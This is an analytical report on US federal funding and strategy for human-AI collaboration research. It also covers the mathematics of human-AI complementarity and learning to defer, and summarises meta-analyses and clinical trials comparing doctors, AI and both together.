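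Federal research on conversation continues with a different emphasis. In 2025 NSF gave the AI Research Institute on Interaction for AI Assistants a $20 million award that runs until September 2030 (Center for Technology and Behavioral Health). Brown University (2025), which leads the institute, says the aim is to develop assistants that interact with people in a trustworthy, sensitive and context-aware way, mainly for mental and behavioral health. Such an assistant has to judge whether a person who says "I'm fine" means it, which is harder than transcribing the words.

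### Human capability

In 2016, "human augmentation" meant building systems that extend what people can do in many fields. The term covered software on ordinary computers, wearable devices such as smart glasses, implants that connect to the brain, and specially equipped rooms. In an operating room, for example, a system might combine readings from several devices to help a medical assistant point out a mistake in a procedure. Another system might remind a user of a past experience similar to the current situation.

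The drafters also included active learning, a technique in which the person improves the AI. The algorithm selects the cases it classifies with the least confidence, and an expert labels only those. Given 10,000 unlabeled scans, it might select the 200 hardest for a radiologist to label. She does far less labeling, and her labels cover the cases where they help the algorithm most. The drafters expected this to increase trust in the algorithm as well.

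The 2023 plan keeps augmentation as an overall goal but no longer treats it separately. It adds skill retention, but only as one of several things that interaction design might affect. This addition is important because a designer who measures only performance with the AI will prefer more help, even when it removes the practice that keeps people competent.

NSF's *CAREER* award record describes a University of Southern California project, begun in June 2026, on interfaces meant to strengthen users' critical and creative thinking. One approach adds friction so that users stop and reflect at key moments. Another has the person and the AI reason about a problem at the same time, and a third divides a task openly between them while the person keeps oversight. The researchers plan to build and test prototypes, and NSF expects to spend about $574,000. If the friction works, users may do slightly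 worse or take longer with the AI but think better without it, so the tests will need to measure both.

The latest official descriptions put less emphasis on skills. The 2026 supplement's AI category has a focus area called "Strengthening human-AI collaboration to enhance U.S. productivity". Its goals are all things people achieve with AI: better decisions, a more productive workforce and more effective military, homeland security and infrastructure operations. Neither this focus area nor CHuman mentions skill retention, and neither plan's collaboration chapter mentions never-skilling. The categories do not direct agencies to fund research on either topic, but agencies still could, and NSF funds related work such as the Southern California project.

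### Interface design

An interface must show people enough of what the AI is doing without giving them more than they can take in. The 2016 plan advises designers to display critical information, the state of the AI and any change in that state. The 2023 version recognizes that a display can inform people so thoroughly that it overloads them. A heat map, a confidence score, a written explanation and three similar past cases might each help a radiologist, but if all four appear with every scan, she may run out of time to look at the scan itself. The right amount also varies, since a trainee may need an explanation that an expert finds distracting.

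Distance can limit how closely people control a machine. Signals take minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so an operator cannot steer a rover around a rock in real time. According to the 2016 document, operators of the Spirit and Opportunity rovers sent high-level goals and left the rovers to carry them out largely on their own. An interface for this kind of work has to help people specify a goal clearly and check the results afterward, because they cannot correct the machine as it moves.

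Control also has to pass back and forth between the person and the AI. For a safe handover, the AI must detect early that it is approaching its limits. The person must notice the warning, work out what is happening and act, and both must know who is in charge in the meantime. The handover fails if the person needs longer to regain situation awareness than the warning allows. Bainbridge's operators came in at least fifteen minutes before taking over, so a ten-second alarm would have been of little use to them. One solution is to keep people engaged throughout, and another is to have the AI hand over control earlier.

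Control can also pass from the operator to the AI. The 2016 plan suggested adaptive systems that take on more of the work when operators are tired or overloaded, and said operators should be able to choose whether to use the AI at all. These two ideas can conflict. An overloaded pilot may be unable to decide whether to hand over control, but an AI that takes over without being asked may surprise the pilot at a critical moment.

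People use what they see on the interface to decide how far to trust the AI. The 2023 document calls for research on keeping that trust calibrated when conditions are uncertain, and notes that some systems continue to learn after people start using them. Calibration is harder with such systems. A radiologist may spend a year learning that the AI does badly on blurred images. If an update then fixes that problem and introduces another, what she learned about when to trust the AI is out of date.

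NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology have given $20 million to the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society, which studies trust. *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition* (Ventsias, 2026) describes the institute's latest small grants. One team will examine reports of AI failures to learn why people react differently to the same failure. It will also test whether explanations suited to people's values rebuild trust better than technical detail alone. An explanation that rebuilds trust could do harm if the AI is still unreliable, so the researchers would need to compare people's trust with the system's reliability.

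### Measurement

Measurement is the clearest addition in the 2023 plan. The plan calls for research to move from describing how people and AI perform together to predicting it, so that designers can compare possible teams and interfaces before building them. Good predictions would also spare designers some slow experiments with people. The plan also calls for testbeds, including virtual ones, that reproduce the complexity of real operations.

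A very simple model shows what a prediction requires. Let A be the AI's accuracy, a the probability that the person ends up with the right answer when the AI is right, and r the same probability when the AI is wrong. The team's accuracy is then

T = A × a + (1 − A) × r.

The invented radiologist's AI reads 90 of 100 scans correctly. If she correctly reads 92% of those 90 and 32% of the other 10, the team gets 82.8 + 3.2 = 86 scans right. She corrects about three of the AI's ten errors but gets about seven scans wrong that the AI had read correctly.

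To predict the effect of a new interface, a designer needs to know how it will change a and r, which can move in opposite directions. A display that makes the AI look more authoritative may persuade the radiologist to accept more correct readings, which raises a, and also more wrong ones, which lowers r. With an AI this accurate, each percentage point of a adds nine times as much to the team's score as a percentage point of r. A designer who maximizes T will therefore tend to favor interfaces that encourage deference. Radiologists who defer may get less practice at reading scans themselves, and T does not measure that loss.

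## How much money does the area get, and is it still treated as separate?

The US budget has no separate line for human-AI collaboration. The closest category is CHuman, which covers research on how people interact with computers. Agencies spent $700.3 million on CHuman in fiscal 2024 and an estimated $715.4 million in 2025, according to the National Science and Technology Council's May 2026 supplement. For fiscal 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026, the Trump administration asked Congress for $367.0 million, 49% less than in 2025.

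The administration wanted to cut most other computing research too, and electronics was the only category that would have grown. Its request would have reduced the AI category by 22% and all federal research on networking and information technology by 33%. Three of the twelve categories would have lost a larger share than CHuman: computer-controlled physical systems such as smart power grids (64%), education and workforce (54%) and communication networks (53%).

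### Which agencies pay for it

| CHuman, millions of dollars | 2024 actual | 2025 estimated | 2026 request | Change, 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 370.0 | 368.6 | 196.3 | −47% |
| Defense Department | 179.9 | 170.0 | 135.8 | −20% |
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | 98.3 | 78.4 | 30.5 | −61% |
| Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) | 26.8 | 77.3 | 0 | −100% |
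| Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality | 16.3 | 16.3 | 0 | −100% |
| Others | 9.0 | 4.7 | 4.4 | −6% |
| Total | 700.3 | 715.4 | 367.0 | −49% |

Health agencies paid for nearly two-thirds of CHuman in 2025, so its budget depends more on medical research policy than on AI policy. The small rise between 2024 and 2025 came entirely from ARPA-H, which funds speculative medical research and nearly tripled its spending in the category. Excluding ARPA-H, CHuman funding was already falling, from $673.5 million to $638.1 million, and NSF had cut its CHuman spending by a fifth before the administration made any request.

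The proposed cut to CHuman was large mainly because the agencies that pay for it were facing deep cuts, so its size doesn't show that officials had turned against the subject. NIH planned to spend 41% less on computing research overall, NSF 57% less and the Defense Department 26% less. Applying each agency's percentage to its own CHuman spending gives a total of about $404 million, which accounts for roughly nine-tenths of the fall.

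However, NSF did protect AI more than its other computing research. Its AI category would have fallen by 25%, compared with 61% for CHuman, which covers research on people and computers, and about 70% for the rest of its computing research.

### How much of CHuman involves AI

Work under CHuman does not have to involve AI, so agencies also estimate how much of it counts as AI research. They put the AI part at $219.7 million in 2024 (31% of CHuman), $254.7 million in 2025 (36%), and $97.1 million in the 2026 request (26%).

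These estimates look rough. NSF attributed 40% of its CHuman spending to AI in all three years, and NIH attributed 37.7%. An actual count of projects would be unlikely to give the same share every year while the budget fell by half, so both agencies probably applied a fixed percentage. The drop from 36% to 26% came almost entirely from ARPA-H, which classed all its CHuman work as AI and planned to stop funding it.

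The Defense Department classed a surprisingly low $6.0 million of its $170 million in 2025 as AI research, although the Air Force had commissioned the National Academies report on human-AI teaming three years earlier. The department may report most of this work under AI or robotics instead.

The amount for human-AI collaboration could therefore be higher or lower than $254.7 million. That figure includes AI projects that involve little collaboration, such as software that sharpens the sound in a hearing aid, and leaves out whatever agencies report under AI and robotics. Sources differ even on the total for AI. The supplement lists about $517 million for AI research at the National Science Foundation (NSF) in the 2026 request, including the AI parts of other categories, while NSF's own *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* gives $655.2 million.

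### What Congress enacted, and the request for 2027

Congress rejected the cuts proposed for NSF and NIH in 2026 and gave both about as much as in 2025, according to George Mason University's guide for its researchers. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a budget hearing, reports that NSF received $8.75 billion for 2026, 3% less than in 2025. The supplement came out after Congress had acted but still showed the president's request for 2026, with a footnote warning that final spending might differ.

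NIH and NSF accounted for 63% of the proposed cut to CHuman, so this decision matters a lot. If both kept CHuman in line with their overall budgets, and every other agency spent only what the administration had requested, the 2026 total would be about $585 million, or 18% below 2025 instead of the proposed 49%. This estimate is rough because Congress doesn't set an amount for CHuman. Agencies can move money between programs, so NSF could receive nearly its full budget and still spend less on research about people and computers.

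According to the supplement, agencies tend to spend more than they first propose in high-priority areas because they receive and fund more proposals. This is another reason to expect actual spending to exceed the request. The supplement gives this as one of two main reasons for the apparent fall across computing research, along with the administration's search for savings. It can explain a modest gap, but it is a poor explanation for ARPA-H's planned drop from $77.3 million to nothing.

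For 2027 the administration has asked for much the same cuts again. It requested $3.96 billion for NSF, 55% less than Congress had just provided. NSF's computing research would get $821.3 million, close to the $836.4 million in the 2026 request. If CHuman kept its share of that money, NSF would have about $30 million for it. The administration proposed a smaller cut for NIH, requesting $41.47 billion, 15% less than the $48.7 billion enacted for 2026, according to the American Educational Research Association's *President's FY 2027 Budget Request Proposes Deep Cuts to Education Research*. With that budget, NIH could keep paying for most of its CHuman research.

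The administration's 2027 request for NSF also proposed eliminating the directorate for social, behavioral and economic sciences, a change the CHuman figures don't reflect. The Ecological Society of America (2026) criticized the proposal partly because the directorate contributes to AI development. AERA notes that other parts of NSF would absorb some of the directorate's activities. The 2023 strategic plan had described making people and AI work well together as a challenge for psychology and economics as well as engineering. Without a directorate for those fields, a psychologist who wants to study the same radiologists for three years would probably have to apply to a program run by computer scientists.

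She would also be less likely to get funding, because NSF expects to fund 7% of competitive proposals under the 2027 request, down from 18%. Reviewers who can approve so few may prefer projects with quick and certain results over a study of skill loss, whose results would be neither.

The administration has asked for an extra $16 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which would bring the center's budget to $27 million. The center tests what AI models can do, where they are vulnerable and whether they threaten national security. These tests are worthwhile, but they mostly examine the AI alone, so they would miss the failures of oversight that worried the 2023 drafters.

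### The technology lists

Human-AI collaboration was consistently on the White House's lists of critical technologies until August 2026. Nextgov's *White House Strategy Names 20 Emerging Technologies Crucial to National Security* (2020) reproduced the first list, which included "human-machine interfaces". The National Science and Technology Council's *Critical and Emerging Technologies List Update* (2022) kept it as one of 19 areas and divided it into augmented reality, virtual reality, brain-computer interfaces and human-machine teaming. The council's *Critical and Emerging Technologies List Update* (2024) had 18 areas, replaced brain-computer interfaces with the broader "neurotechnologies" and kept human-machine teaming in the same area.

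The latest list, an appendix to the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), has only 14 areas. Officials shortened the 2024 list partly by merging areas, for example by combining AI with robotics and autonomous systems. But they removed human-machine interfaces and gas turbine engines without merging either into another area.

Most of the old subfields have moved elsewhere. Brain-computer interfaces are now under future computing, and neurotechnologies are under biotechnology. Augmented and virtual reality no longer have their own entries, but "advanced spatial computing" probably covers much of the same work. Human-machine teaming is the only old subfield with no obvious new place. The AI and autonomy area lists autonomous command and control, groups of AI systems that work together, and ways to identify and authenticate autonomous agents. Its entry for "interpretability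 and control" comes closest to teaming, since people need to understand an AI to oversee it, but a researcher could study that without observing a person at work.

The omission matters more now because the list has a new purpose. In 2022 and 2024, officials cautioned against reading it as priorities for funding or policy. In 2026, they told agencies to dedicate part of their research to the listed areas. A program manager at a military laboratory could once cite the list to support a teaming project, but now has to argue that the project belongs under AI and autonomy.

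Still, the omission may not have been deliberate. The drafters described the subfields as illustrations, "not meant to be comprehensive", and promised more detailed strategies for each technology, so the one for AI could bring human-machine teaming back. The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* is similarly cautious about the omission of AI models that anyone can download.

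The new strategy also gives a good reason to study human-AI collaboration. Its drafters warned that military uses of advanced technology leave less time for decisions. The National Academies committee had found that people are slow to take over when a system fails, and having less time makes this worse. The Pentagon could respond by taking people out of more decisions, or by finding out how to keep them effective in the time that remains. Either way, it would need experiments to learn how much time people need.

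### Research priorities for 2028

The White House also tells agencies each year what to favor in their next research budgets. Science adviser Michael Kratsios and budget director Russell Vought set the priorities for fiscal 2028 in *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (2026). Their 14-page memo does not mention human-AI collaboration, human-machine teaming or human-computer interaction. It mentions brain-machine interfaces once, as a technology that depends on basic biology.

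The memo is mostly about using AI to speed up science. Kratsios and Vought asked agencies to fund AI as a new instrument of discovery, "not merely as a tool to augment existing capabilities". They were contrasting new kinds of research with small improvements to old ones, not rejecting AI that helps workers. But in the laboratories they described, an AI system would generate hypotheses, run experiments, interpret the results and try again in real time, leaving little for people to do. A scientist supervising one would be in much the same position as Bainbridge's control-room operators.

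Kratsios and Vought also want to move money toward the physical sciences, engineering and foundational biology, and away from the broader life sciences. NIH pays for about half of CHuman, largely for medical purposes, so this shift could reduce CHuman's funding even if nobody intended it.

Some of their principles would still support research on human-AI collaboration. They argued that the government has an advantage in work whose benefits take a long time to arrive, reach many people and are hard for a company to capture. They also called for more grants of five years or longer. A study of whether doctors lose skill over several years of using AI fits both criteria better than many projects in the fields they named. An agency could use these principles to justify funding such a study, but the memo doesn't prompt agencies to do so.

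### The missing strategic plan

Officials have not yet replaced the 2023 strategic plan, the last one to treat human-AI collaboration as a priority of its own. In April 2025, the White House asked the public how to rewrite it to secure American leadership in AI. NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025) collects 332 responses. In July 2025, the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which directed its science office to produce a new research plan, according to Curl's index of the recommendations. As of June 2026, NITRD's list of publications did not include the new plan.

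The Action Plan is not a substitute because it mainly covers policy and industry. The House Science Committee (2026) describes the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* reports that Kratsios, testifying in January 2026, summarized the plan's priorities as fewer barriers to innovation, plentiful energy and exports of American technology.

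The 2023 plan is therefore still the most recent, but agencies have little reason to follow one that the White House has said it will rewrite. This weakens the case for studying skill loss in particular, because the 2023 plan mentions skill retention and the 2028 memo does not.

### China, the EU and the UK

China has moved human-AI collaboration from its research agenda into its plans for the whole economy. In August 2025, its State Council issued guidelines for an "AI Plus" initiative to spread AI through industry, science and public services. The guidelines call for human-machine collaboration in teaching, social science research methods and how companies organize work. They also set a target for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027, which encourages people to use AI whether or not it helps them do better.

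The European Union has the strongest reason to keep funding the subject. Horizon Europe runs until the end of 2027, and the AI Act's oversight requirement will create a need for this research whatever happens to budgets. The British government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 is closer to current American policy, concentrating on computing power, data, skilled workers and getting businesses and public services to adopt AI.

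### Absorbed into AI research

The United States government has absorbed human-AI collaboration into AI research rather than dropping or renaming it. The supplement's summary of the AI category lists collaboration second, after foundational methods, the same position it had in the 2016 plan. The National Science Foundation (NSF)'s 2026 request includes "human-AI interaction" among about a dozen topics in foundational AI research, alongside computer vision and robotics. NSF has also told computer scientists about a $100 million investment in AI institutes whose work includes human-AI collaboration.

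While budgets are falling, the administration has protected AI better than most computing research, so a project on human-AI collaboration may be safer if it is funded as AI research than under CHuman.

But AI money does not necessarily go to research on people. NSF proposed to raise its AI spending by 3% between 2024 and 2026, from $635.7 million to $655.2 million, while cutting AI spending in the computer science directorate by 17%. AI spending would rise from $20 million to $50 million in the biology directorate, from $2 million to $24 million in the geosciences, and from $12.4 million to $15 million in the social and behavioral sciences. However, the 2027 request would abolish the social and behavioral sciences directorate.

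The reason for funding the research has also shifted from the failures of human oversight toward productivity, although the supplement still mentions reducing AI risks. Oversight and productivity require different experiments. To measure productivity, an agency can compare how many scans radiologists read correctly per hour with and without AI over a few weeks. An oversight study has to include cases that the AI gets wrong, and test the same radiologists again without AI after they have used it for years.

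## When does a person with AI do better than either alone?

The 2016 plan predicted that people and AI would perform best together because their strengths differ. But different strengths help only if the team can tell who is right when the person and the AI disagree. For a simple task, a short calculation shows how often the team has to choose correctly.

### The condition for complementarity

Some tasks have only two possible answers, such as whether a scan shows a clot. As before, H is the person's accuracy alone, A is the AI's and T is the team's. If the person's and the AI's errors are independent, the AI is equally likely to misread a scan whether or not the person misreads it. Both are then right in a fraction HA of cases, only the AI is right in A(1 − H), and only the person is right in H(1 − A). In the rest, both are wrong, and they give the same answer because there is only one wrong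 answer to give.

When they agree, the person has no reason to change the answer. When they disagree, one of them must be right and the person has to choose. If the person chooses correctly in a fraction q of the disagreements, the team's accuracy is

T = HA + q[A(1 − H) + H(1 − A)].

The team beats the AI when T > A, which rearranges to

q > A(1 − H) / [A(1 − H) + H(1 − A)].

The right-hand side is the share of disagreements in which the AI is right. A person who always deferred to the AI would choose correctly that often, and the team would be exactly as accurate as the AI. The team does better than the AI only if the person chooses correctly more often than that. Tossing a coin (q = 0.5) would put the team's accuracy halfway between the person's and the AI's.

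Suppose a radiologist reads 80% of scans correctly on her own. The table shows how she would do with three different AI systems.

| AI alone | Scans on which they disagree | q needed to beat the AI | Team if q = 1 | Team if q = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 29% | 0.59 | 97% | 88% |
| 95% | 23% | 0.83 | 99% | 92% |
| 99% | 21% | 0.96 | 99.8% | 94% |

When the AI is more accurate, she has to settle a larger share of their disagreements correctly to match it, and she can improve on it less. With the 85% system, she has to settle 59% correctly, and perfect judgment would add 12 percentage points to the AI's accuracy. With the 95% system, she has to settle 83% correctly, and perfect judgment would add only 4 points. If she settles 70% correctly in both cases, she beats the weaker AI by three points and falls three points short of the stronger one. Switching to the stronger AI would still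 raise her accuracy from 88% to 92%, so augmentation would increase even though complementarity would disappear.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) derives a version of this condition that is easier to check. If the person never changes an answer that they and the AI agree on, the team beats the AI only if the person is right in more than half of the cases where they overrule it. A hospital can count these cases without measuring how well its radiologists read alone, and the rule holds whether or not the person's errors are independent of the AI's.

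Being right in half of the overrulings amounts to the same thing as settling 83% of the disagreements correctly, though it sounds much easier. In 100 scans with the 95% system, the radiologist and the AI disagree on 23, and the AI is right on 19 of those. If she overrules it five times and is right three times, the team reads 96 scans correctly, but the hard part is choosing which five to overrule.

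### When both make the same mistakes

In practice, the person's and the AI's errors are rarely independent, because some cases, such as blurred scans, are hard for both. If b is the share of cases that both get wrong, the team's accuracy can't exceed 1 − b, because nothing prompts the person to reconsider an answer that the AI confirms.

If their errors were independent, the radiologist and the 85% system would both misread 3% of scans (b = 3%). Suppose b is actually 9%, while each is as accurate as before. Now only the AI is right on 11% of scans, and only the radiologist is right on 6%. To match the AI's accuracy, she has to settle 65% of their disagreements correctly instead of 59%, and the best possible team accuracy falls from 97% to 91%. If b reaches 15%, she misreads every scan that the AI misreads, so the team can't do better than the AI, however good her judgment. If the two never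 misread the same scan, the best possible team accuracy is 100%.

Two equally accurate systems can therefore differ greatly in how much they could help. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested language models on several sets of real-world forecasting questions and found that their errors overlapped too much with people's for the combination to reliably beat either alone. Prompting the models to err differently from people had little effect. If that holds in other fields, developers would have to address the problem during training. That would support the objection that a separate research area for collaboration may come too late to influence the model.

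*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who, like the radiologists in the study by Agarwal and colleagues, treats the AI's advice as independent even though it draws on some of the same evidence as their own judgment. When the overlap is large, advice from a weak AI makes the person less accurate, because misusing the advice does more harm than the little new information in it does good. A very strong AI does better alone than with the person. The two together can do better than either alone only when the AI's strength is between these extremes, and that range narrows as the overlap grows. When the overlap is small, even a weak AI makes the person more accurate.

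### Letting the system choose who decides

An alternative to having the person settle disagreements is learning to defer, in which developers train the system to sort cases into those it answers itself and those it hands to a person, who then decides alone.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced the idea as an improvement on rejection learning, in which a model hands over any case it is too unsure about. They pointed out that this ignores how well the person receiving the case would handle it. If a model is bad at detecting melanomas that lack pigment, rejection learning would send possible cases even to a doctor who is worse at detecting them, when the model should answer despite its uncertainty. If the doctor knows a certain disease particularly well, the model should hand over possible cases of it even when it is fairly confident.

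To learn the doctor's strengths, the system needs examples of the doctor's decisions. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to use such examples to train two components together, a classifier that predicts the answer and a "rejector" that decides whether to hand the case over. The ideal rule is simple. The system should hand over a case x when

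P(the person is right | x) ≥ P(the AI's best answer is right | x).

Suppose 80 of 100 scans are clear and 20 are blurred. The AI reads 95% of the clear scans and 60% of the blurred ones correctly, and the radiologist reads 80% of both correctly. Alone, the AI gets 88 right and she gets 80. If the AI reads the clear scans and she reads the blurred ones, they get 92 right, and she reads only a fifth of the scans. This is complementarity without anyone having to judge the AI's advice. But if she could read only half of the blurred scans correctly, the AI should read all 100.

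The main weakness of this approach is that only one of them decides each case, so the other's knowledge goes unused. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) illustrates this with an artificial task that has four possible answers and two clues, one visible to the AI and the other to the person. A medical equivalent would be four equally likely diseases, where the scan narrows them down to two and the patient's history narrows them down to a different pair that shares one disease with the first. Each party alone has to guess between two diseases and is right half the time. Handing the case from one to the other doesn't change that, but combining the clues identifies the disease every time.

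Another weakness is that most of these systems assume a person's skill stays the same. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms in a workshop. The radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning. A system that had learned their early-morning accuracy would send them too many cases by noon.

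Mou and colleagues built a system that takes the person's recent record into account, and it outperformed standard learning to defer in tests with simulated experts. In a hospital, the record would be harder to get, because someone has to establish which of the radiologist's answers were correct, and the system gets those answers only for the cases it hands over. Radiologists may also lose skill over years of relying on AI. A system that detected the decline would send them fewer cases, which would give them less practice.

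A simpler way of dividing the work has succeeded with real people. In the fact-checking experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), the AI judged the claims it was confident about and human raters checked the rest. Together they reached 90.3% accuracy, better than either alone. Individual raters scored 82.7% without help, but some of that difference comes from using a majority vote among raters for the 90.3% figure.

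The experiments also tested whether AI assistance helped raters with the claims they received. It helped in an earlier round, when the raters' unaided accuracy was 75.1%. By the later round, the raters had more practice, and showing them evidence the AI had found no longer made a measurable difference, although dividing the claims still worked.

### What the pooled experiments found

In most experiments, the AI gives advice and the person decides. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Nearly all of those experiments predate the widespread use of chatbots, so the results mostly describe how people worked with earlier AI.

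The meta-analysis uses Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores typically vary. On average, people with AI beat people alone by 0.64, a medium to large improvement that counts as augmentation. But they fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), so there was no complementarity on average.

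The type of task mattered. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, the teams fell short by 0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, they came out ahead by 0.19, but that figure comes from only 34 comparisons and its confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero. The difference between the two types of task was statistically significant, so the evidence that collaboration works better for creation than for decisions is stronger than the evidence that teams outperform both people and AI working alone on creation tasks.

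Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered even more. When people alone outperformed the AI, the team beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

Their bird and hotel examples allow a rough check of this explanation. Assuming that the person's and the AI's errors were independent, people classifying birds correctly settled about 86% of their disagreements with the AI, and needed to settle 61% correctly to beat the better of the two alone. People detecting fake hotel reviews settled about 60% correctly and needed 69%. The requirement was a little lower for birds, but the bigger difference was in how well people chose. On the hotel reviews, they would have done better by accepting every answer the AI gave.

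In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the experiments contain little evidence about other ways of organizing the work. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task from the start. Those teams did better than either alone by 0.22 on average, but with so few results the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87.

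The 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern for generative AI, using almost entirely different experiments. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. The shortfall drops to 0.20 without eight unusual experiments. The confidence intervals for the two meta-analyses overlap, so the larger shortfall in 2026 doesn't show that collaboration has become less effective.

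This time, dividing the work was associated with better results on both measures. The researchers regard this as a lead for future experiments, because they tested many such factors without adjusting for the number of tests, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The finding fits the fact-checking results, and a government that wants complementarity could reasonably fund experiments on how to divide work before funding more on how to present advice.

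AI agents did most of the searching, reading and data extraction for the 2026 meta-analysis. A model from another company rechecked 30 papers at each stage. Its decisions matched 90% of the original ones about which abstracts to keep and 83% of those about which papers to include, and it found no wrong numbers in the extracted data. A bigger limitation is that the meta-analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so many of the AI models tested are probably much less capable than those people use now. If people have not become better at judging AI advice since then, today's human-AI teams could fall further short of the AI alone.

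The evidence from medicine alone is thin. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten eligible studies published by June 2025. In the two that graded diagnosis and treatment decisions together, clinicians scored 4.9 percentage points higher with a language model. But the expected range for a new study's result runs from 32 points worse to 41 points better. In studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians with AI did not consistently beat it.

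### Doctors, AI and both

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians gained little from access to a language model that scored much higher on its own. The trial gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases, and researchers randomly gave half of them access to the model. These physicians had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

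Physicians did benefit in a later trial with a stronger model, GPT-5.4. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) gave 101 US physicians cases based on real questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Each physician wrote treatment plans for six cases, two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tools they liked. Specialists had rated thousands of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Plans lost points for including harmful actions or leaving out necessary ones, and they lost more points for more serious errors.

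The physicians scored higher with AI than without it, but still lower than the best models alone. When they used GPT-5.4, they averaged fewer than two exchanges per case and left many of its good recommendations out of their plans. Wu and colleagues calculated that adding everything GPT-5.4 recommended to the physicians' own plans would have scored higher than either the plans or the AI's answers alone, which means the physicians and the AI knew different things.

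The scoring makes this gain look somewhat larger than it would be in practice. Plans often got no credit for actions they only implied, which favored longer plans, and doctors may leave out advice that seems too obvious to write down. Still, the result shows how a treatment plan differs from a yes-or-no question. If a physician thinks of one necessary test and an AI thinks of another, the plan can include both without anyone having to choose between them.

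Less experienced people can also do better with AI than either would alone, as long as they notice things about a case that the model overlooks. In a randomized trial on rheumatic diseases, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model made more accurate diagnoses than either unaided students or the model alone.

Campagner and colleagues collected data from seven studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis, and then gave a final answer. The last column, calculated from their counts, shows how often doctors were right when they disagreed with the AI and kept their own diagnosis.

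| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | Right when overruling the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries (MRI) | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart rhythms (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Spinal fractures (X-ray) | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |
| Bleeding risk (endoscopy) | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Small-bowel inflammation (endoscopy) | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Ulcerative colitis (endoscopy) | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
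| Colorectal lesions (endoscopy) | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |

Doctors working with AI did better than either alone in three of the seven studies, the same three in which doctors alone were more accurate than the AI. This matches the pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the other four, doctors were wrong more often than right when they overruled the AI.

Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their own counts suggest a different explanation. In the four studies without complementarity, the doctors kept their original diagnosis in 68% to 87% of disagreements. They were overruling the AI too often, like the radiologists who neglected AI advice in the study by Agarwal and colleagues. The doctors had to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, which may have made them reluctant to change it. The AI was simulated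 in five of the seven studies, so doctors might behave differently with a system they use every day.

The best way to combine a person with an AI depends on how much harm each kind of error does, as well as on accuracy. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* compared an AI with one emergency physician on chest X-rays and simulated two fixed rules for combining their readings. Reporting a problem when either flagged one caught 90.0% of the problems but correctly cleared only 90.0% of the normal readings, compared with 97.0% for the AI alone. Requiring both to flag it correctly cleared 99.5% of the normal readings but caught only 45.0% of the problems. A hospital might prefer the first rule for a collapsed lung, which can kill, despite the extra false alarms, but insist on the second before an operation with serious risks.

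### Will complementarity last as AI improves?

People who expect the human contribution to disappear often point to chess. Briefly's *Anthropic's CEO says we're in the 'centaur phase' of software engineering* quotes Dario Amodei, CEO of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that 15 to 20 years ago a person checking an AI's moves could beat either a person or an AI playing alone. Today the AI is better without the person. Amodei expects the same in software engineering, where he thinks the period when human-AI teams, or "centaurs", do best may be very brief.

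The formula supports this for tasks where people's own accuracy stays about the same. The most a person can add to the AI's accuracy is H(1 − A), which shrinks toward zero as A approaches 1. For the radiologist who reads 80% of scans correctly, this maximum is less than one percentage point once the AI reaches 99% accuracy.

A person may also have to compete with a second AI for the job of checking the first. Wu and colleagues had language models review and combine each other's treatment plans. Teams of models from different companies did better than models from one company that reviewed their own work, probably because the models in the mixed teams made different mistakes. If a hospital wants a second reader whose errors differ from those of its AI, another AI may be cheaper than a doctor and easier to combine with the first.

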